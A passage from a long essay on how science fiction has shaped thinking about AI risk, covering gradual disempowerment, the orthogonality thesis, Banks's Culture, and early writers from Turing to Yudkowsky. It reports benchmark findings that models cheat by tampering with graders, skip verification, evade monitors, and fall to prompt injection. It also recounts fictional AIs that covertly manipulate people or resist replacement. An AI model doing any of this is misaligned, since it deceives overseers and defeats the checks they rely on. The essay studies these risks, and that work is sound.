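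The problem grows with scale. A person can reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of death, but if a billion people each take that chance once, about a thousand will be expected to die. A system that guards all of them and tries to prevent deaths without considering what people want to do will forbid the activity. The humanoids do follow their instructions, but those instructions cover only safety. A better directive would let adults accept risks to themselves, though someone would still have to decide whether a person who refuses help is making a sane choice or is in need of help.

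No present AI system can impose itself like this, but people voluntarily hand over choices to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to disempower the user. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships, where, for example, the AI wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. The study measured potential harm, not actual harm. Conversations with this potential became more common over time, and users rated them more highly than others. Butler would have recognised the danger that companies, by building more of what users approve of, may unintentionally encourage more of these conversations.

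### Rulers that nobody can check

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, four computers called the Machines run the world economy, each managing one region. The world's elected leader, Stephen Byerley, notices small errors in their work. The people harmed by these errors are mostly connected with the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. Byerley suspects its members of disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and wants to suppress the Society.

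The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines are doing it on purpose. They have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity. Humanity would suffer without the Machines, so they are gently moving their opponents out of positions of influence, and they keep quiet about it to avoid upsetting anyone. Calvin approves. She thinks people never controlled their future anyway, because economic forces and the need to survive had always determined their choices.

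Calvin may be right about what the Machines did, but her evidence doesn't show why they did it. Computers that cared only about staying in charge would also have ruined their opponents quietly and explained nothing. To learn their motive, Byerley would need to examine the Machines' reasoning or see what they did when humanity's interests conflicted with their own position. He can't do either, and he can't switch them off to find out because the world economy depends on them.

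Experiments suggest that having a person check a machine's work is often not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had first won the readers' trust with ten correct suggestions, then planted errors in 12 of 40 cases, far more than a real system would make. The figures therefore show how easily people can be misled, but don't measure how often it happens in hospitals.

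Another trial in the same review gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. A hospital that believed these numbers would have a reason to remove the doctor, and then nobody would be there to notice the model's errors. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps most where its output is easy to check. A doctor can quickly check a marked patch of bowel, but checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one.

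### Focus

In Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky*, people take the place of intelligent machines. Nobody in the Slow Zone can build a true AI, so the Emergents, a slave-holding civilisation, use human experts instead. They infect the experts with a virus called mindrot, then use a device like a medical scanner to make the virus release toxins in chosen parts of the brain. The victims, called the Focused, become obsessed with a single speciality and care about almost nothing else. They translate, analyse data and write programs brilliantly.

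Pham Nuwen, who is secretly plotting against the Emergents, is tempted to use Focus himself. He has spent his life trying to build an interstellar civilisation that won't collapse, and tireless, loyal experts seem to be what he needs. He gives up the idea when he understands what Focus does to its victims.

Rulers normally need the cooperation of engineers, clerks and soldiers, who can go slow, leave or rebel. Focused experts can't refuse, so an Emergent manager needs only the equipment. But the managers come to depend on work they can't do or check themselves, and they fall when Pham's conspirators subvert their systems and the spider-like aliens below secretly subvert their Focused.

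### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary AI progress could take away people's influence for good, with no sudden leap in ability and no machine plotting to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
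2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies that profit from replacing workers spend the profits on influencing the law.
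6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people may become unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate people and listen to them. If it could tax AI companies instead and use machines for its administration and defence, it would lose that reason, even if the constitution stayed the same.

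People might not notice their loss of influence, because they could be getting richer. Labour now receives about 60% of US national income. Suppose an economy of size 100 pays its workers 60. If AI makes it grow to 400 while labour's share falls to 20%, the workers receive 80 and are a third better off. But their wages buy only a fifth of what the economy produces, so businesses have much less reason to care what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

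Alignment alone would not prevent this drift. Even if every company's AI did exactly what the company wanted, each company would still gain by replacing people before its rivals did. Skill loss adds to the drift, because people who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, which makes the takeover more likely.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies fight over new technology, and people act on what they expect, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail. Fear of AI might therefore cause upheaval well before AI could cause it directly. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape both law and opinion, so the means of resistance would all weaken together.

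Jedlička is right that a slide into dependence with no serious opposition would be historically odd. His argument makes the outcome less certain, though not necessarily better, because a conflict over AI could also end badly. Much depends on timing. Workers may win a lasting settlement if they strike while their employers still need them, but once machines can do everything, employers lose nothing from a strike.

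### When dependence does harm

An obvious reply to these stories is that all civilisation rests on dependence. Butler included this reply in *Erewhon*, where a second scholar argues that machines are just extra limbs and that a man digging with a spade has lengthened his forearm. Hardly anyone in a city could grow enough food to live, and few people regret it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* likewise weighs the limited evidence of skill loss against the long record of earlier technologies, and notes that a person and an AI together are often more capable than the person was before.

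The reply is correct about dependence in general. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls delegation benign when it doesn't become harmful to the user, and counts the erosion of the user's own abilities as one such harm. That seems too strict as a general rule, since most people can't shoe a horse and have lost nothing that matters as a result. A more useful question is whether society could manage without the machine if it had to.

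That requires some people to keep the skill, and enough time for others to learn it from them. Forster's authorities made a return impossible when they abolished the respirators. Hospitals could preserve the skill by having doctors work regularly without AI, but some patients would get worse care as a result. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in nearly eight more patients per hundred when the AI was on, which gives hospitals a reason to let the practice lapse.

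Someone also has to be able to tell whether the machine is doing its job, and which people have learned to do that job themselves. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) examined the practice records of competitive programmers, including some who reached the ICPC, a university contest that bans AI. Among recent entrants who reached the ICPC, those whose practice had shifted most towards an AI-assisted pattern tended to do better without AI. Yao attributes this to the qualifying process, which screened out people who let AI replace their practice and kept those who used it to practise more. Two programmers can hand in identical work when both use AI, so only a test without it shows which of them could catch its mistakes.

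Even a dependence that people can't reverse may be safe if it runs both ways. City dwellers need farmers, but farmers need the city's money and machinery, and no single farmer can starve a city. Butler's comparison with clover is reassuring in this respect, because his machines can't reproduce without people, so people always have something to withhold. In Kulveit's scenario, people lose that leverage once machines can design, build and pay for other machines. People would then depend on AI, but neither AI nor its owners would depend on them, and people's welfare would rest on goodwill. Some writers have thought that goodwill could be enough, most famously Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels describe people living very happily under machines that don't need them.

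## Stories in which superhuman minds are good for humanity

Iain M. Banks (1954–2013), a Scottish novelist, introduced the Culture in *Consider Phlebas* (1987) and kept writing about it for the rest of his life. The Culture is a civilisation of about thirty trillion people who have no money, no laws and no need to work. Superhuman AIs called Minds run its starships and its Orbitals, the enormous ring-shaped habitats where most people live. People in the Culture have already lost the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, but they live very happy lives.

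### Why the Minds keep people

In *A few notes on The Culture*, which the novelist Ken MacLeod posted to an online newsgroup for him in 1994, Banks says the starships don't need humans, who rank aboard them "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". But the humans are well looked after. They live for three and a half to four centuries, mostly in bodies like those of people in their mid-twenties, and most can switch off pain at will. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, so the AIs aren't exploited either. Anyone can propose a referendum, and every human and machine it affects has one vote. A murderer gets an offer of treatment and a "slap-drone", a robot that follows them for life to prevent a second murder.

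Banks gives the Minds several reasons to put up with all this. Earlier AIs design them to want to live, to understand things and to enjoy their own thoughts. The few that turn out badly can choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile. Banks told Conyers (2011, *In conversation with David Conyers*) that people also give the Minds "a reason to live and something to do". He also thought that no self-respecting AI would want to fill the universe with copies of itself, because it would find the result boring.

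The argument from boredom applies only to machines that can get bored. Banks's Minds would miss the variety because their designers made them curious, but a machine that wanted only copies of itself would not, so this argument also depends on how the machine is designed.

Banks's figures support a better argument, although he doesn't make it himself, that kindness would take few resources. He calculates that the matter in the Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with room for perhaps 50 billion people. Eight billion people would therefore fill 16% of one Orbital. That portion would use about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's mass and give them three times the surface area they have now. A mind that could build on this scale would need to care about people only very slightly to give them a good life.

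In the novels, intelligence alone doesn't seem to produce even that much care. In *Look to Windward* (2000), Minds always take after the society that built them. A "Perfect AI", which its builders have deliberately left without cultural baggage, always Sublimes at once, meaning it leaves the physical universe. The Culture is almost alone in taking this personally, according to *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), a review of the novel. Banks told Strange Horizons in 2010 that Subliming is ultimately a selfish act. So in his fiction, a superhuman mind built without cultural baggage doesn't harm people, but it doesn't stay to help them.

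The Minds that do stay can make terrible mistakes. In the same novel, the Chelgrians have a brutal caste system, and the Culture manipulates their politics so that a low-caste candidate wins high office. A civil war follows and kills five billion Chelgrians. Banks's defence was that the Culture admits the error and corrects its statistics.

Some readers distrust the Minds. The online essay *the culture novels as a dystopia* argues that they rule by physical strength and surveillance and have locked in the values they started with. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* is milder, describing a liberal utopia that may contain grounds for its own critique. Banks's own account partly supports the suspicion. He writes that even the most arrogant ships pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova, which implies that a ship can ignore its guests' vote.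 The freedom to leave is more substantial. When ships and habitats voted on whether to fight the Idiran War, the minority declared itself neutral and broke away, and much of it never rejoined.

### Successors instead of guardians

Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) raises the question of whether people should welcome being surpassed, though it has no AI. Aliens called the Overlords station their ships above the world's cities and, with very little force, end war, poverty and cruelty to animals. They stay hidden for fifty years because they look like devils. People become safe, rich and rather idle, and produce little new art or science. Then the children begin to dream of real planets around other suns. They gain power over matter, stop responding to their parents and fuse into one mind. The adults have no more children and die out, and the new mind consumes the Earth as it leaves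 to join the Overmind, an immense group mind that has absorbed other species. The Overlords work for the Overmind, though they can never join it, and they came to keep humanity safe until this happened.

Parents usually hope that their children will surpass them, and these children do, but in a way that none of their parents would have chosen. If the Overmind is as magnificent as the Overlords believe, humanity has produced something of great value. But only the children benefit, and they no longer know their parents, who have no say in what happens. Clarke had some reservations himself, since the book carried a notice that its opinions were not the author's.

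The Overlords treat people well for about a century, and each year gives people more reason to trust them. They do mean well, in their way, but they are also waiting, without telling people, for an event that will end the human race. Until then, they behave much as guardians with no hidden purpose would.

### When minds have to compete

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) starts cheerfully. Manfred Macx, who gives his inventions away, helps uploaded lobsters (software copies of lobsters' nervous systems) escape their owners. He thinks the way the law treats them will set a precedent for uploaded humans. But over the next two generations of his family, businesses turn into software and trade with one another faster than anyone can follow. The new system, Economics 2.0, is so efficient that ordinary people can't compete in it and can join only by replacing so much of their minds that they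 stop being human. Its inhabitants, whom the remaining humans call the Vile Offspring, dismantle the inner planets to build computers. The humans retreat to Saturn and later leave the solar system. Their cleverest ally is Manfred's robot cat, which has upgraded its own mind far beyond theirs and has been manipulating the family for decades.

This can happen without the Vile Offspring hating anyone, because the planets are worth more to them as computers and nobody can set one aside. Banks saw the same danger in markets, which he thought had no mechanism for distinguishing unused matter from suffering beings, and he gave the Culture no market.

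Competition also matters, because minds that use resources to help people grow more slowly than rivals that don't. How far they fall behind depends on the share they use. Suppose two groups of minds could each grow by 10% a year, but one uses a thousandth of its growth to help people and so grows by 9.99%. After a thousand years it is only about 9% smaller than its rival. If it uses a tenth of its growth and so grows by 9%, the rival ends up more than 9,000 times as large. Competing minds could therefore give people the small share that Banks's figures suggest without falling far behind, provided that they wanted to and that no rival took that share.

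### The orthogonality thesis

Unless the good outcome in these stories is luck, it depends on the premise that greater intelligence brings better values, or at least kindness to the weak. Banks came close to stating this premise when he told Strange Horizons that the Culture's values were really "sentient values", to do with intelligence, empathy and altruism. He also hoped that people might invent AIs "smarter and more decent than we are". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, at first believed that "the Powers will be ethical".

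The premise that greater intelligence makes a mind kinder has some merit, because a lot of cruelty rests on mistakes. In Iain M. Banks's *Look to Windward*, high-caste Chelgrians think their caste system is part of the natural order, and a mind that knew better wouldn't have this excuse. But some cruelty involves no mistake. A perfect understanding of pain could help someone torture people as well as nurse them.

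Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the opposing view its standard form, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something that an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. An ideal planner of this sort chooses the action *a* that gives the highest value of

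Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum covers every possible outcome *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to that outcome, and U(*o*) is how much the planner wants it. A more intelligent planner estimates the probabilities better and considers more actions. Neither improvement changes U. If a programmer reversed the sign of a chess program's scores, the program would search just as deeply for ways to lose.

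The thesis fits the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom argues that it could hold even if Hume was wrong, because an agent might have a desire strong enough to override its moral knowledge, or it might plan very well but lack whatever faculty makes moral knowledge compelling.

Bostrom claims only that these combinations are possible, not that they are all equally likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the modest practical point that skill at reasoning about means doesn't guarantee that a system will care about human welfare. A system indifferent to people could still want the matter and energy of the planet they live on, since these are useful for almost any goal.

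The main philosophical reply is that some truths may motivate anyone who understands them. If cruelty really is wrong, and nobody can fully grasp this without wanting to avoid cruelty, then a mind above a certain level of intelligence could not be cruel. The online essay *the domain of orthogonality* argues that a large share of Bostrom's combinations would then be impossible. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt them whether or not its designers want it to.

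This reply assumes that moral truths exist and that they motivate whoever knows them. The second assumption is much harder to defend. Someone who follows a proof will believe the theorem but may not care about it. *Against Coercion* holds that praise and blame make sense only because moral agents can break moral rules. If so, a superintelligence could knowingly break them too. Moral truth also might not favour human beings, and could require them to make way for something greater, as they do in *Childhood's End*.

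A different objection is that intelligence and values can't be separated so neatly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs, so evolved intelligence is full of values from the start. This is a fair criticism of the formula, since a trained neural network has no separate component for U. But it shows only that intelligence comes with some values, which may be bad for others, as a cat's are for mice.

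Other critics point to how sensibly current AI systems answer moral questions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a model whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up cancer research. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) goes further, saying that its data appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis, because general competence seems to bring common sense. It also attributes fictional machines' bad decisions to misunderstood instructions in 14.8% of cases, conflicting goals in 11.9% and self-preservation in 5.1%. A more intelligent machine would misunderstand less, but intelligence wouldn't obviously fix conflicting goals or self-preservation.

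Good answers are some evidence about whether the systems that companies actually build behave better as they become more capable, though a system can know the right answer without acting on it. Good answers can't refute a claim about what is possible, but the narrower question about real systems matters more in practice.

### Cheating, training and capability

AI agents often have a chance to pass a task by cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives the examples of skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from stray data and tampering with the code that grades their work. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures how often leading models cheat across 25 scenarios.

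| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The worst of these models cheats nearly eighty times as often as the best. Even the best cheats in 0.8% of runs, which gives it about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred runs if each run is independent.

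In the table, two of the strongest models available cheat least, which might encourage someone who believes that intelligence brings decency. But the tracker can't show whether capability or training explains this, because the models differ in both. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend between capability and cheating in its own hacking tests. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat some of the time, and AISI thinks the differences depend substantially on how developers trained each model, including the alignment training. Gray Swan gives a similar explanation in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, saying that if developers reward a model whenever its work passes a check, it may learn to get past the check and skip the work.

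AISI also saw models write out the question of whether an action would be cheating and then take that action. When AISI asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. At least in these systems, it is evidently possible to understand a rule without following it, as we would expect from Bostrom's thesis.

Good behaviour also consists of several qualities, and a model may be stronger in some than in others. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for one of Nvidia's models. Rates also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but its rate was 11% on CheatBench,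 a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that it was still the most honest model on CheatBench, where Grok's rate was 78%.

All this supports Banks's account of the Minds more than it supports the idea that intelligence makes them kind. Conduct seems to depend heavily on upbringing, which for an AI means the rewards it gets, the rules its developers teach it and perhaps even the stories they train it on. That is moderately good news, because developers can change an AI's upbringing.

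It can't show how a superintelligence would behave. These models are all worse than the best people in at least some kinds of thinking, and a pattern among them may not hold for more capable minds. They also learned from human writing by broadly similar methods, so they are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of the minds that Bostrom's thesis covers. A model with a low cheating rate may have sound aims, or it may have learned which shortcuts testers look for. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that models in training can learn to evade monitors because that is the most efficient way to earn their reward. Testers can still catch much of this. If a mind were far cleverer than its testers, even a score of zero would leave people about as unable to judge its aims as they were with the Overlords.

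### What company leaders say they took from fiction

Several people who run AI companies admire Banks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind comes closest to acknowledging a debt. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, quote him calling the Culture novels "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future" (AGI is AI with human-level abilities in every area). Elon Musk, who founded xAI, claimed in 2018 to be a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". According to the blog post *The future of AI*, he told VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, in 2024 that AI would probably bring about the Culture's kind of "space socialism".

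In the 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls the Culture's values "a winning strategy" because they come from countless small decisions that tend to draw people onto the same side (quoted in *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right*, 2024). This argument is about cooperation and doesn't require clever minds to be kind by nature. Amodei is less confident in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he keeps returning to a scene from the film *Contact*. In it, an astronomer says that if she could ask aliens one question, it would be how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves.

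The evidence for other claims of Banks's influence is weaker. Jeff Bezos has called Banks a personal favourite, and Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for a public reading list, but neither fact shows that the novels shaped their aims. The evidence is weaker still for Sam Altman of OpenAI, for whom Boucher and McAvan cite commentators who see a resemblance to the Culture.

Boucher and McAvan argue that the Culture gives these leaders a ready-made way to describe a good future under superhuman machines, one that makes government by those machines seem beyond politics. They don't think the leaders are simply trying to make the novels come true. They also quote Stross's complaint that Silicon Valley's billionaires have mistaken cautionary tales for a road map. The complaint fits *Accelerando* better than Banks's novels, because Banks thought the Culture would be a good place to live.

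But Banks's utopia is an odd one for a company to adopt. He told Strange Horizons that he pretty much despised American libertarianism, and summed up the Culture as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". Its Minds are citizens, and nobody owns them or sells access to them. He also told Conyers that the Culture was "more of a symbol, not a blueprint". He said he had so far resisted explaining how it came to be both so powerful and so decent, so a company that wanted to build it would have to work that out for itself.

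## How science fiction entered early thinking about AI risk

Company leaders who praise Banks rarely explain what they would have done differently without his novels. The people who first wrote about the dangers of AI left a better record, because several of them named the stories they had read, and one gave the page. Showing that a story influenced them, rather than just that they read it, requires some sign that they went on to think or do something new.

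Abbate has collected examples showing that people in computing read Vinge's *True Names* and that it influenced some of them. Daniel Hillis, who invented an influential supercomputer, recommended the novella in 1992 as a guide to what virtual worlds might be like, but he never said it had inspired his machine. Tim May, a former Intel physicist, read it in 1986. He wrote that the story and David Chaum's research on digital money had together motivated the "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto" he distributed in 1988. May might have written the manifesto without Vinge, since Chaum's research was leading him toward the same ideas. The designers of Habitat, an online game of 1985, said Vinge had inspired them, and they put his face on the game's currency.

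### Turing and Wiener

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon surpass people. He said the machines wouldn't die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Turing used Butler's ending and had evidently read him, but he doesn't seem to have taken his argument from Butler. Butler's scholar feared machines that would spread because people found them useful, even if the machines couldn't think, whereas Turing's machines would win by thinking better than people. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a similar warning that Turing gave that year without drawing on Butler. He said that even if people kept such a machine subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at strategic moments, they should feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

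Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, relied on stories more heavily. In a December 1959 lecture, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. People who believed this had dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might take over. Wiener replied with the example of checkers programs that adjusted their strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

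Wiener then considered what could happen when a machine works faster than its owner can follow. If a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production, the owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped the program six months earlier. His more frightening example was a machine that learns from war games when to launch real weapons. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules while destroying the country.

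Wiener set these examples beside several old tales. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man uses a magic talisman to wish for £200. His son dies in an accident at work, and the company sends the family £200 in consolation. In a clear early statement of the alignment problem, Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

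The argument does not depend on the tales, because the bottle factory also has a goal slightly different from its owner's and a process that runs too fast for him to correct. But the tales may have introduced the assumption that machines take instructions literally. Wiener observed that magic in such stories grants the words of a wish and ignores the sense. We can't learn from a fable whether machines behave like that. Present AI models are much better than a monkey's paw at working out what somebody meant, although some still pass a test by cheating instead of doing the task, which is roughly what Wiener feared.

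He also compared intelligent machines to slaves. Masters want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but Wiener thought nobody could be completely both. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman owners. This argument doesn't depend on fiction, but Wiener offered no evidence for it.

### Good and Minsky

I. J. Good's case is harder to judge because he admitted an interest in science fiction. In 1965, after stating his condition that the machine be docile, he remarked that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He had been making the argument since at least *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), which describes the "explosion" that would follow once a machine could design a better machine. Good thought the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important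 thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Three years later, Good (1962) described a way to achieve this. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby would cost many times as much, and matching the baby Newton a little more than that. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Vinge was in high school that year and had published nothing, so Good can't have got the idea from him.

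Good could have got the idea from somebody else's fiction, but the only story he mentions in his 1965 paper gave him an objection to answer. In that story, which he doesn't name, a machine refuses to design a better machine because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. The rest of his reasoning was about brains, computers and money.

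Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain", which would mean a gain or a loss of £100 quadrillion. Good was clearly enjoying himself, but he knew that some readers would find his remarks fanciful, and he insisted that these matters were real, urgent and deserving of emphasis outside science fiction.

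Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT, had more to say about novels than Turing, Wiener or Good. According to Abbate, Minsky gave the keynote speech at a science-fiction awards banquet and made Vernor Vinge's *True Names* its main subject. He was then invited to write an afterword for the 1983 second edition. A version survives as *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984). Minsky expected that programmers would stop spelling out every step and instead express what they wanted, and that intelligent programs would write the code.

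Minsky thought this would be convenient but dangerous. Anyone who lets a servant choose the means may discover too late that the servant misunderstood the goal, as happens in "The Monkey's Paw". In a revised text, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky added that our goals are themselves ambiguous, so someone who met a genie would probably use the first wish to ask what they themselves wanted most. People nevertheless like to believe that their wishes are clear and merely hard to express.

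Minsky saw the "ultimate risk" in programs that make themselves more and more powerful. He thought people would be tempted to build them partly to avoid the effort of deciding what they wanted, and that a slight, careless design error could lead such machines to put their own goals ahead of ours. He then described ways this happens in fiction. Williamson's humanoids protect people from themselves. The computer in D. F. Jones's *Colossus* decides on its own to save people from an enemy they hadn't suspected. HAL, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, decides that people can't properly appreciate the mission they gave it. Vinge's Mailman has ambitions of its own.

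*True Names* affected Minsky enough that he wrote an afterword to it, but it can't have given him the idea of runaway self-improvement. He had already written in 1966 that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once programs could genuinely improve themselves. In a magazine article about AI researchers, Darrach (1970) quotes him predicting a machine of average human intelligence within three to eight years. The machine would educate itself to genius level in a few months, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach smiled nervously when he realised how readily he had believed this, and compared the feeling to being taken in by clever science fiction. The complaint that such forecasts sound like science fiction therefore dates back to at least 1970, and scepticism about Minsky's dates was justified.

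### The sentence on page 47

The best evidence that science fiction changed the course of AI safety comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to turn worry about AI risk into a field of research. On 7 September 1998, aged 18, he posted a short essay called *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) to the Extropians email list. It describes how he borrowed *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's stories, from the library. On page 47 he read Vinge's claim that with the creation of minds greater than our own, history would have reached "a kind of singularity" and the world would "pass beyond our understanding". Yudkowsky thought that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

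Yudkowsky's account is better evidence than Tim May's because he named the page, wrote about two years after reading it, and did go on to spend his life on the subject. However, the sentence comes from Vinge's commentary on his failed attempt to write about a superhuman hero, in which he described falling over an abyss, and not from a story. Yudkowsky was persuaded by a few lines of argument that happened to be in a science-fiction book.

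About a decade later, Yudkowsky told the story differently in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, on the site Read the Sequences. He wrote that he met the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and knew at once that he would work on it, but that the moment was not a dramatic revelation. In retrospect, he wrote, it was merely obvious that smarter minds would change the future more than nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules), which he had planned to work on since he was eleven. He didn't mention Vinge. Both accounts describe the same decision, but the earlier one makes it more dramatic. The earlier account is probably more reliable about where he found the idea, but it may well be less reliable about how the moment felt, since its title adapts Robert Oppenheimer's line about becoming Death.

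Yudkowsky published his first essay on the subject, "Staring into the Singularity", on 18 November 1996, aged seventeen. Its best-known passage is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of research, and that computers as clever as people take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

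2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

The speed would become infinite after four years if nothing got in the way. The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one took twice as much work as the last, the extra speed would only offset the extra work, and doublings would still arrive every two years. By 1998 Yudkowsky had admitted that large parts of the essay were wrong. He later told the science journalist John Horgan that nobody can use the growth of computing power to predict when AI will arrive, because AI is a software problem.

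Yudkowsky took over some of Vinge's vocabulary but changed what it meant. Vinge's Powers are mostly indifferent to lesser beings, and one of them, the Blight, is malevolent. Yudkowsky used the same word for minds that he was sure would be ethical and would upgrade him into one of them. He also treated the Singularity as a goal, whereas Vinge mainly treated it as something that was going to happen. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky set out the technologies, resources and actions needed to reach it and proposed an institution for the purpose. He acknowledged his debt to Vinge in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), a page of guesses about life after "Vernor Vinge's Singularity".

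People on the Extropians list had come to the idea through different books. Hal Finney had met it in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, where the last witness's account suggested to him that technology had been joining people into a group mind. Yudkowsky was barely nineteen when he replied to Finney in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998). He agreed that most of Vinge's stories are about improving people, and said that only *A Fire Upon the Deep* has Powers made purely of AI. He thought Vinge wrote about improving people for the sake of the plot. Improving people would take years and leave time for a story, but an AI could improve itself so quickly that an author needs "a great big Zone" to hold it back. He expected that in reality AI would come before improved people.

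Others on the list also moved between fiction and forecasting. Yudkowsky wondered what would become of his little brother, who was growing up with a copy of *The Spike*, a book about the Singularity by the novelist and critic Damien Broderick. Broderick, Yudkowsky and Vinge all took part in the Singularity debate with Finney and colleagues. The circle was so small that people who seemed to agree independently had often read the same books and one another's messages.

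### The first doubts

In the post that describes page 47, Yudkowsky was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He thought they might do so simply for efficiency, even if they didn't feel threatened by people. He accepted that his work might lead to a painful death for himself and everyone else. He even asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater, much as Clarke's Overlords might have done.

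He added that his commitment would hardly change if the probabilities of these dark outcomes ranged anywhere from 0% to 90%. This sounds reckless, but he had an argument for it, which he reconstructed and condemned years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, also on Read the Sequences. Suppose that *p* is the probability that life has a meaning, and that if it has none, every outcome has the same value *c*. Write *B* for the value of building a superintelligence if life does have a meaning, and *N* for the value of not building one. The expected advantage of building is

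*p* × (*B* − *N*) + (1 − *p*) × (*c* − *c*)

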